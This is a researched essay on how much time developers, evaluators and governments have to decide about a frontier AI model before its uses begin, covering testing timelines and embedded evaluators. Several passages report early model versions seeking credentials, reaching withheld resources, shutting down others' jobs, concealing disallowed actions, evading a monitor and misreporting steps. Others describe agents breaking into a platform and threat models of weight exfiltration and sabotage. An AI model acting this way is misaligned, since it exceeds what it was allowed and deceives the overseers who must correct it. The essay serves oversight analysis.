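# How much decision time separates building a frontier AI model from its effective release

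## What counts as building a model, and what counts as releasing it?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build such models, and most people use them through a chat window or a programming tool. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model can do tasks such as writing, programming and answering questions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

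A company with a new model has to decide whether to sell it, restrict it, keep it for its own staff, or perhaps shelve it, and governments may want a say in that decision. How much time they have depends on which use they are worried about. Staff can start using a model well before customers do, the model could be stolen before launch, and a rival may build an equally good one in the meantime. Measuring the decision time requires knowing when a model starts to exist and when it is effectively released, and both dates are hard to define.

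### From raw data to open weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, gives a standard account of how developers make these models. They first collect and clean an enormous amount of data. In the next stage, pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but works poorly as an assistant.

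Post-training turns the base model into something people would want to use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. They then wrap the model in other software, such as filters, web access and an interface. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is the product OpenAI builds around it.

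Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). A checkpoint from late in training is a working model, and anyone with access can run it while training continues.

Internal deployment is use only by the developer's own staff and systems. In a limited release, selected outsiders also get access. In a general release, any member of the public or paying customer can send requests to the model, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The Safety Report uses "model release" for both hosted access and downloadable weights. This usage is common but a little unfortunate, because a company can switch off hosted access but not weights that others have downloaded.

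A model doesn't have to go through all of these stages, or in this order. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and think a growing number may never be used anywhere else. Two kinds of release can also happen together. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single set of weights under two names, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners who defend important software. Fable 5 went to everyone, with added classifiers, which are programs that detect requests on risky subjects such as hacking and biology and hand them to an older model. Whether Anthropic had released the model to the public therefore depends on whether one means the weights with these safeguards or without them.

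### Why "finished" has no single date

Developers don't train, test and release a model in separate, consecutive steps, so the last day of training isn't a natural starting point for measuring decision time.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic says it put several snapshots into provisional internal use throughout late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Staff used them widely for ordinary engineering. A small set of outside customers also tried earlier versions of the model. So some internal deployment and a little limited release involved versions other than the one Anthropic eventually sold.

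OpenAI went further with a coding model it launched in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the team used early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage its own deployment and diagnose its test results. It's hard to call that mere testing, because the early versions were helping to shape later ones before the public version existed.

Training can also continue after release. The clearest case is Composer, the coding tool Cursor's model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor serves a checkpoint to real users, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from the interactions, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, checks the result for regressions and serves the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, so in the strict sense of "finished",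 Composer can be finished several times a day. Nobody would want to deliberate separately about each version, and the changes are mostly small. In one comparison, edits by the retrained model survived in users' code about 2% more often. But many small changes can add up to a large one, so it makes sense to date when a capability arrives, whichever version brings it.

Testing is similarly untidy. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risks on several snapshots. Tests in which human experts probe the model or try to accomplish something with its help take longer, so Anthropic ran those on an earlier snapshot. It then used the automated scores to argue that the earlier snapshot was about as capable as the later version. It also dropped the old heading "Release decision process" from that part of its system card,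 partly because it had not released the model generally and partly because the same assessment informs whether and how to continue training.

European regulators have dealt with the problem by defining when a model's lifecycle starts. Under European Commission guidelines quoted by PPC Land, a trade news site, a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards. That includes changes made after the model has reached the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. This rule is workable for deciding when duties apply, but it doesn't measure how long anyone has before a particular use begins.

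### The decision window

Two definitions help. Effective release is the point from which others can use a capability whether or not its developer still wants them to. It may come with an official release of weights, or with a theft, or when somebody else builds a model that can do the same things. The decision window is the time between learning what a model can do and the start of a given kind of consequential use. Written out, for a use $u$:

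$$W_u = t_u - t_k$$

Here $t_u$ is the date a given use begins, and $t_k$ is the date the people with authority over that use learn what the model can do. Each kind of use has its own window. The windows all start on the same day if the same people decide about every use, and they run concurrently, so adding them together would make no sense.

A hypothetical model finishes training on day 0, and staff start using it on day 1. The company's leadership gets the test results on day 10. Selected partners get access on day 42 and the public on day 105. On day 225, another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

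| Kind of use | Begins on day | Leadership learns on day | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | 1 | 10 | −9 days |
| Limited release | 42 | 10 | 32 days |
| General release | 105 | 10 | 95 days |
| Open-weight equal | 225 | 10 | 215 days |

The first window is negative because staff had been using the model for nine days before anyone in charge knew what it could do. Leadership could still stop the use on day 10, but until then it had gone ahead without a decision that took the model's abilities into account. The company would probably say it held the model back for 105 days, but leadership had nothing to decide on for the first ten.

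Physical weapons usually leave a gap between building and use. The United States Army set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, on July 16, 1945, and the bombing of Hiroshima followed 21 days later. To use the weapon, an officer then had to sign an order, and a crew had to fly a bomb for six hours from a Pacific island to the target. With software, testing and use are much the same act. Someone has to run a model to find out what it can do, and the copy that answers an examiner's questions can write working code the same day. It needs computers and, for longer tasks, some supporting software, but a frontier developer already has both.

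The windows in the table are quite sensitive to $t_k$. If the company tests a late checkpoint and has its results by day −20, before training ends, every window grows by 30 days, and the one for internal deployment goes from −9 to 21. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends something similar in its 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It says labs should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and should try to forecast them even earlier. The drawback of testing a checkpoint is that the results apply only to that checkpoint, and the model may have improved by day 0.

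The window also depends on who is learning about the model. If a government first hears about the hypothetical model on day 42, when the partners get it, the government has zero days before limited release and 63 before general release, compared with the company's 95 before general release. Its window for internal deployment is −41 days, meaning that it heard about the model 41 days after internal deployment.

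"Learning what a model can do" is a matter of degree. The Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Anthropic says that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. If a customer discovers on day 130 that the invented model can do something the tests missed, then the window before general release was −25 days for that capability, however careful the company had been. The reasonable choice for $t_k$ is probably the day when results good enough to act on reach someone who can act, though people will disagree about which day that was.

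Staff may also use a different version of the model from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. Internal users may also be able to change instructions and settings that customers cannot. Test results for the public version may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves for staff.

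The start of internal deployment is also debatable. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it, so decision time ends on the first day that staff have access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define an internally deployed model by its use. It must carry out privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, but the public may be able to use it too. This definition includes a public model that also helps to train its successor, which the exclusive definition leaves out. For timing, though, access is the safer marker, because an outsider may never find out on which day a model began privileged tasks. How soon after access that happens is a separate question.

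### Which steps can be undone

A short window matters less if people can reverse the step at the end of it, and METR's essay sorts the steps by whether they can. A company can prevent further misuse by customers by taking a model off its public service, and further harm from internal use by no longer using the model internally. But once training has produced the weights, someone might steal them, and halting all further training doesn't remove that risk. Deleting every copy would, but only if no copy had already left the company.

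Internal deployment, limited release and general release are reversible because the model runs on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can withdraw access. Withdrawing access doesn't undo the results of earlier use, however. Code that the model wrote stays in the codebase, and later models that it helped to train remain. Customers keep the answers they have saved and can use them to train another model, a practice called distillation.

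Copied weights count as an effective release. The Safety Report says that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released", that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. A stolen copy has the same properties, but the developer may not know it exists.

In the invented example, effective release comes on day 225, when an open-weight model matches the developer's, rather than at general release on day 105. During the 120 days between, the developer could still shut the service down and leave the public without the capability, provided that no one else had matched it. If a closed rival reached the same level on day 150, effective release would come that day, because the first developer could no longer withhold the capability alone, although the two companies together still could. If a thief had copied the weights on day 5, effective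 release would have come that day, five days before the test results. The company would still have had its 95 days to decide about the public launch, but it could only have decided who besides the thief should have the model.

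## How long do companies hold and test a model before release?

Developers announce launch dates but seldom publish the date a model first worked. Estimates of how long a company held a model therefore have to start from some other event, such as the end of pretraining, the first day of wide use by staff, or the day an outside tester received a checkpoint.

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists many of the known dates, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list, mostly from system cards and testers' reports. Chen spot-checked and corrected the results, and asks anyone who needs verified figures to check the original sources. The testers include METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The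 intervals below come from Chen's list and developers' announcements. A dash marks a missing date.

| Model | Earliest dated event | Limited release | General release | Known interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022: pretraining ends | — | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025: METR receives a checkpoint | — | August 7, 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 13, 2025: UK AISI begins testing | — | November 24, 2025 | 11 days |
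| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 24, 2026: Apollo receives a checkpoint | — | February 5, 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026: wide internal use begins | April 7, 2026 | None | 42 days to limited release |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2, 2026: SecureBio begins testing | — | April 2026 | 28 days at most |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | — | June 9, 2026 (Mythos 5) | June 9, 2026 (Fable 5) | Same day |
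| Gemini 4 Argon | — | September 30, 2026 | October 13, 2026 | 13 days from limited to general |

GPT-4's seven months start at the end of pretraining, so they include the work of turning a base model into a usable assistant. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model that August, but how long each had access is unknown. The holding time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the model was trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, so his remark fits a holding time of anywhere from two to nine months.

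For GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the two Opus models, the interval starts when an outside tester received the model or began testing it. The developer already had a working model by then, so these intervals are minimums. OpenAI deployed GPT-5 broadly inside the company before its outside safety tests finished, according to *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology.

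Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest start date. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a short internal review, and announced access for partner organisations on April 7. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Because of these results, the company decided not to offer it generally, though staff already had the model by then. On June 9, 105 days after staff got Mythos Preview, the public got Fable 5, a separate model of similar overall ability. Its classifiers block the hacking abilities that had worried the company.

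How long Anthropic held Fable 5 itself is harder to establish. Anthropic refers to "extensive internal use" before the launch, which could mean weeks or months. The date when internal use of Gemini 4 Argon began is also missing. On September 30, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google was first giving the model to a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence. Thirteen days later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google therefore kept the model to selected outsiders for those 13 days, but its own staff could have been using it for any length of time before then.

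The intervals in the table start at different events, so they don't establish a fall from seven months to a few weeks. GPT-4's interval starts at the end of pretraining and Mythos Preview's at first wide use by staff, and months of post-training could separate those two events. Identifying a trend would require the date on which pretraining ended for several recent models.

### How long outside evaluators get

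The dates for outside testing are better, because testers often record when they received access. Chen's list includes these cases. The last column gives the largest number of weekdays that the stated period could contain.

| Model | Evaluator | Time available | Working days, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | September 3–9, 2024 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 or 15 |
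| GPT-5 | METR | Checkpoint four weeks before launch; three weeks of testing | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Less than a week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | April 2–9, 2026 | 6 |

The obvious yardstick is the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to Chen, the Code calls "at least 20 business days" (four calendar weeks) appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same number for substantially novel systems.

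Only GPT-5 meets the benchmark, and only if one counts every weekday from METR's first checkpoint to the day before launch. METR tested the model for three weeks, and it is unclear whether it still had access in the fourth. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's own figure for its longest continuous outside access was more than two weeks and no more than three, so three weeks is probably the fairer number. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for less than a third of the benchmark time, and the UK AISI had Opus 4.6 for 15% of it.

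These cases may not be typical, since many developers use outside testers without disclosing how long the testers had. Some developers report longer periods. In the same comparison, the longest continuous access for outside testers was between three and five weeks at Google DeepMind, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks at xAI. Neither company named its testers, so outsiders can't easily confirm the figures or find out what the testers did with the time. The comparison had no entry on outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), which covers a later model, mentions that outside evaluators received an early snapshot to test the company's policy on which requests the model should decline, a much narrower job than looking for dangerous abilities.

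The twenty-day figure doesn't apply to every model. The Code exempts a model if its developer has already shown it to be comparably safe to another, or if no evaluator can be found after reasonable efforts, and a small update to a well-understood model may need less time than a new one. Outsiders also do only part of the testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5 in-house, and three days at the UK AISI doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 had only three days of testing in total. Short access mainly limits independent checking, because a tester with three days can run its existing tests but has little time to develop new ones.

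Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 before its launch because it needed more time. Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another on Monday, January 26. The model launched on Thursday, February 5, eight working days after the second checkpoint, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest. It concluded that it would have to develop further experiments, which would take "a significant amount of time". Anthropic launched the model anyway and disclosed this in the system card, so readers learned that Apollo had neither cleared the model nor found against it. That is more useful than a thin report that looked like approval.

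### What a test needs before it can change a launch

A tester who finds a serious problem on the last day of access has probably found it too late for anything except a postponement. For a test to change the model itself, someone has to build the test, run it and make sense of the results. The developer then has to fix the model, and someone has to run the test again. If access starts on date $t_a$ and the launch is on date $t_g$, all of this fits only when

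$$t_a + b + r + m + f + r' \le t_g$$

where $b$ is the time for building the test, $r$ for running it, $m$ for interpreting the results, $f$ for the fix and $r'$ for the second run. Suppose a tester with 20 working days spends eight on building, four on running and three on interpretation. The developer then has five days for the fix and the second run together. That might be enough to adjust a filter, but it's very tight for retraining.

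Evaluators need time to build new tests because old ones stop working as models improve. Anthropic reports that METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, and that the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR therefore couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tasks and would have needed to develop harder ones to do so. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, it called the evaluation preliminary and said that a more confident one would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

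Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own tests. Mythos 5 passed the top human threshold on all but one task in the company's suite for AI research ability, so Anthropic no longer relies on that suite to show that a model falls short of its danger line. Its most important evidence that Mythos 5 fell short was that staff had used the model heavily and it didn't seem close to replacing senior researchers. I think this evidence is reasonable, but it takes a while for staff to gather, so a company that depends on it can't finish learning what a model can do before internal deployment starts.

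Some tests are slow because they need people. For Mythos 5, Anthropic organised five teams to work through catastrophic biological scenarios, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user. Outside experts then graded the results. Anthropic ran these trials on an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. It expected the final version to be about as capable in the ways that mattered, but didn't compare the two directly.

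Interpreting results can take longer than planned because the test itself may be faulty. During the Mythos 5 evaluations, Anthropic discovered a bug in a test that scores a model on how much faster it can make a small language model train. Earlier runs had used different processors, which affected the scores. On consistent hardware, Mythos Preview's average speedup rose from about 42-fold to 61-fold, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 59%. The bug had affected every past run, including results Anthropic had already published, though correcting it did not change the general picture of rapid improvement.

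How long a fix takes depends partly on whether it changes the model's weights. A developer can add or tighten a classifier without changing them. For Fable 5, Anthropic concentrated on making its new classifiers robust and broad "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and left improving their precision until after the launch. A less precise classifier is faster to build, but it wrongly blocks more customer requests until it is improved. Changing what the model has learned requires more training, which produces a new checkpoint to test.

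The dates in Chen's list suggest that developers leave very little time for this last stage. METR delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 on a Friday, and OpenAI launched the model the following Thursday, with three full working days in between. For o1-preview, two full working days separated the end of METR's evaluation from the launch. The UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 ended at most one working day before the launch.

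These gaps look a little worse than they are. Testers can share findings as they go, so a developer may hear about a problem well before the final results, and it can always postpone the release. Testing can also continue after launch. Outside testers had snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024 until late June, about six weeks after its release on May 13. The later results could still lead OpenAI to change or withdraw the service, but they came too late to inform the decision to launch.

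### Evaluators inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement called embedding. Embedded evaluators have continuing access to staff, records and unreleased checkpoints, and don't have to wait for a nearly finished model. In the inequality above, embedding moves $t_a$ back into training, so evaluators can build tests before a launch date is set.

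Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that giving external testers more time with a final checkpoint wouldn't be enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise during internal deployment, long before release. Others depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to alarms. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It happened so early in development that Apollo thinks no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it now does embedded evaluation, but the point about timing holds regardless.

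On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that publishing everything relevant to safety would help malicious users or competitors. It would rather let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

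METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Testing a finished model from outside could not have answered that question. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outside readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

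OpenAI followed on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

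METR's part is the most relevant to decision time. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It will be able to sample checkpoints from the run and see its monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. If METR finds a problem in an early checkpoint, OpenAI can change the training before it has a product to delay. The six-week and four-month projects are both well over the Code's 20 business days, but they cover much more than one model, so the comparison somewhat overstates the time available for each.

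Whether OpenAI has delivered what it promised is disputed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge, though he considers the four organisations good choices and their projects valuable. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

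Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But the public then learns of a problem later than the developer does, so its decision window shrinks by however long the fix takes. If the model goes on sale during that period, customers will be using it without knowing what the assessors found.

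GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalating concerns in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026). Regular reports would be of limited help, because a quarterly report could easily describe a model that its developer has already replaced. Anthropic, for example, launched Opus 4.6 just 73 days after Opus 4.5. An evaluator who finds an urgent problem would have to take it straight to people who can stop the launch, and the company could still go ahead.

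## How soon does a new model start doing important work inside the company?

Anthropic gave its safety staff one day to examine Claude Mythos Preview before opening the model to widespread internal use on February 24, 2026. Earlier models had no such review period. Anthropic let staff start using them as soon as tests during training suggested that a checkpoint was ready, and early checkpoints could go straight into programming tools where a model runs commands by itself.

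### What one day of review could find

Anthropic added the review because the model had improved so much during training that people worried about what it might do on the company's own network. They were concerned about misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers and users want. For 24 hours, only a small group of testers could use the model. Anthropic kept it out of agentic tools, in which a model works through many steps without a person directing each one.

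Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. The team repeated this test on a version of the model in which they had suppressed the internal signs of recognising a test. They also ran the model on a week of real prompts from staff programmers, checked whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal model weights. Research leaders reviewed one combined recommendation before letting staff use the model in agentic tools.

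The results were mostly reassuring. The team saw no evidence of a consistent hidden goal, and the model refused to help steal weights or cryptographic keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have taken steps it hadn't.

The team did not see the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most, which arose in long sessions on networked computers. Automated tests imitate such sessions poorly. A small group of testers also couldn't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model, and the 24-hour limit encouraged people to look for obvious failures.

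Rarity made the job harder still. Anthropic reports that early versions took an action they appeared to recognise as disallowed, and then tried to conceal it, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. If a behaviour has probability $p$ in each interaction, and the interactions are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ interactions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A team could produce that many in a day only by automating nearly all of them, and automation already worked poorly for long sessions.

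Staff found the model very useful, but it occasionally went to extreme lengths to finish a task. Early versions searched for login credentials nobody had given them, reached resources Anthropic had deliberately withheld, posted internal material publicly and shut down other people's running jobs. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. It is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response. It has not seen equally severe behaviour from the final version, though that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

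Anthropic admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed these versions. For the dangers the team did test, leadership had results shortly before staff got the model, so the decision window was only hours. Anthropic learned the level of risk from recklessness in long sessions at some point between February 24 and the announcement on April 7, so the decision window for that danger was negative, by as much as 42 days.

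Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main safeguard. They would put more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring and recurrent authorisation, where someone must approve continued use at intervals. Recurrent authorisation seems particularly useful here because, if staff discover a problem in the third week, a decision about whether to continue is already scheduled.

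### The risk report dated the same day

Also on February 24, Anthropic published a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a Risk Report assessing the dangers of its models. The most capable model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. The report contained nothing about the much stronger model that staff were starting to use.

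Critics asked whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview. The policy required coverage of every publicly deployed model, and of internal models only when Anthropic determined that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Mythos Preview met that description by April, when Anthropic judged its overall misalignment risk to be higher than for previous models. Whether it did in February depends on what the company knew then. The review had just gone well and the worst incidents had yet to happen, but Anthropic had been worried enough to hold the review, its first of this kind. The coincidence of dates looks bad, but if the company had wanted to keep the model out of the report, it could have left critics no grounds for objection by waiting a day before giving it to staff.

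*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* makes a separate complaint about the weeks that followed. For some internal deployments, Anthropic's policy called for a published discussion, within 30 days, of how the new model affected the previous Risk Report. Thirty days from February 24 was March 26, and Anthropic published its discussion 12 days later, on April 7. The post also argues that giving a few outside customers early access may have counted as public deployment, in which case the discussion was due immediately. Anthropic's best defence is probably its statement, in a system card published before this criticism, that it didn't know the level of risk at first.

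That defence shows a weakness in the rule. If a company must tell the public about an internal model only when it judges the model dangerous, a company that recognises the danger late may also disclose it late. Outsiders are least likely to hear about a model when staff first start using it, which is also when the company understands it least.

Independent review takes even longer. METR (2026) published its assessment of the February report's section on automated research on May 8, 73 days after the report's date. It thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The argument relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had miscounted one missing answer as a negative. METR still accepted the conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, because its own evaluations and months of public use had by then provided better evidence. The conclusion was sensible, but Anthropic's staff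 had largely moved on from Opus 4.6 by the time METR published its assessment.

### How a model helps to build its successor

METR raised concerns about internal use before Mythos Preview. In January 2025 it argued that testing before public release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and children's toys. A powerful AI model can endanger other people while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, or employees may misuse it for practical or ideological reasons. AI agents may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside computers. Tests that finish after internal use begins come too late to prevent employees from misusing the model or agents from pursuing unintended goals.

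METR also objected to the secrecy. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to take precautions long before anyone uses the results, and METR wanted AI companies to take precautions just as early and to tell the public how they were managing the risk. It conceded that secrecy has some value, since thieves are less likely to try to steal a model they don't know exists.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research made a related argument in April 2025, in the paper that predicted the most advanced systems would appear first inside the companies that built them. They focused on what happens when a company uses such a system for AI research. If the system is misaligned, it could pass its faults on to the models it helps build, and people might gradually lose control of the process without any single failure to alert them. A company could also gain a great deal of power this way before governments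 or the public noticed, because a system used only internally has no public launch.

In early 2025, the idea that new models would soon do important work inside the company was mostly a forecast, but the evidence has since become much more concrete. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and safeguards, with and without frequent human involvement. It could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days without AI. It had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions Anthropic listed.

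A new model's ordinary work inside the company can affect the models that come after it. Code it writes for training software may still be running when the next model trains. If it generates training examples, its mistakes and habits can end up in the next model's weights. It can also run experiments that researchers use to decide which ideas to pursue. Models also help evaluate one another. For example, Anthropic relied extensively on existing Claude models as graders and monitors during the training and evaluation of Mythos Preview. If an existing model overlooks a fault, the new one may keep it.

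Anthropic's list of possible harms follows these routes and includes hidden flaws in code that a later misaligned model could exploit, corrupted training data, and deliberately poor work on safety research. The company rated the overall risk as very low, partly because it had seen no sign that Mythos Preview had a coherent harmful goal, but higher than for its previous models. Ordinary errors can spread by the same routes even if the model has no harmful goal.

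The amount of this work has grown quickly. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code means much less than eight times the research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's effective output has more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The estimate depends heavily on the one about code quality, since AI models can easily produce more lines than a task needs.

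### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026, tried to measure the acceleration from inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used for training), headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They also reviewed performance data for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

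The main public measurement uses an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of one that the research group Epoch AI developed to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared the rate at which Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with the earlier rate:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{index points gained per month, recent}}{\text{index points gained per month, earlier}}$$

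| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be a surprise |

An acceleration of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks have clear right answers, and few of their questions are still hard for Anthropic's models, so it's uncertain how well the figure applies to messier work.

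METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It also thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that the unusually large improvement in Mythos Preview came from advances human researchers made without significant help from AI. AI's share appears to have grown since then. Even so, METR reports that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by themselves, although researchers described "signs of life".

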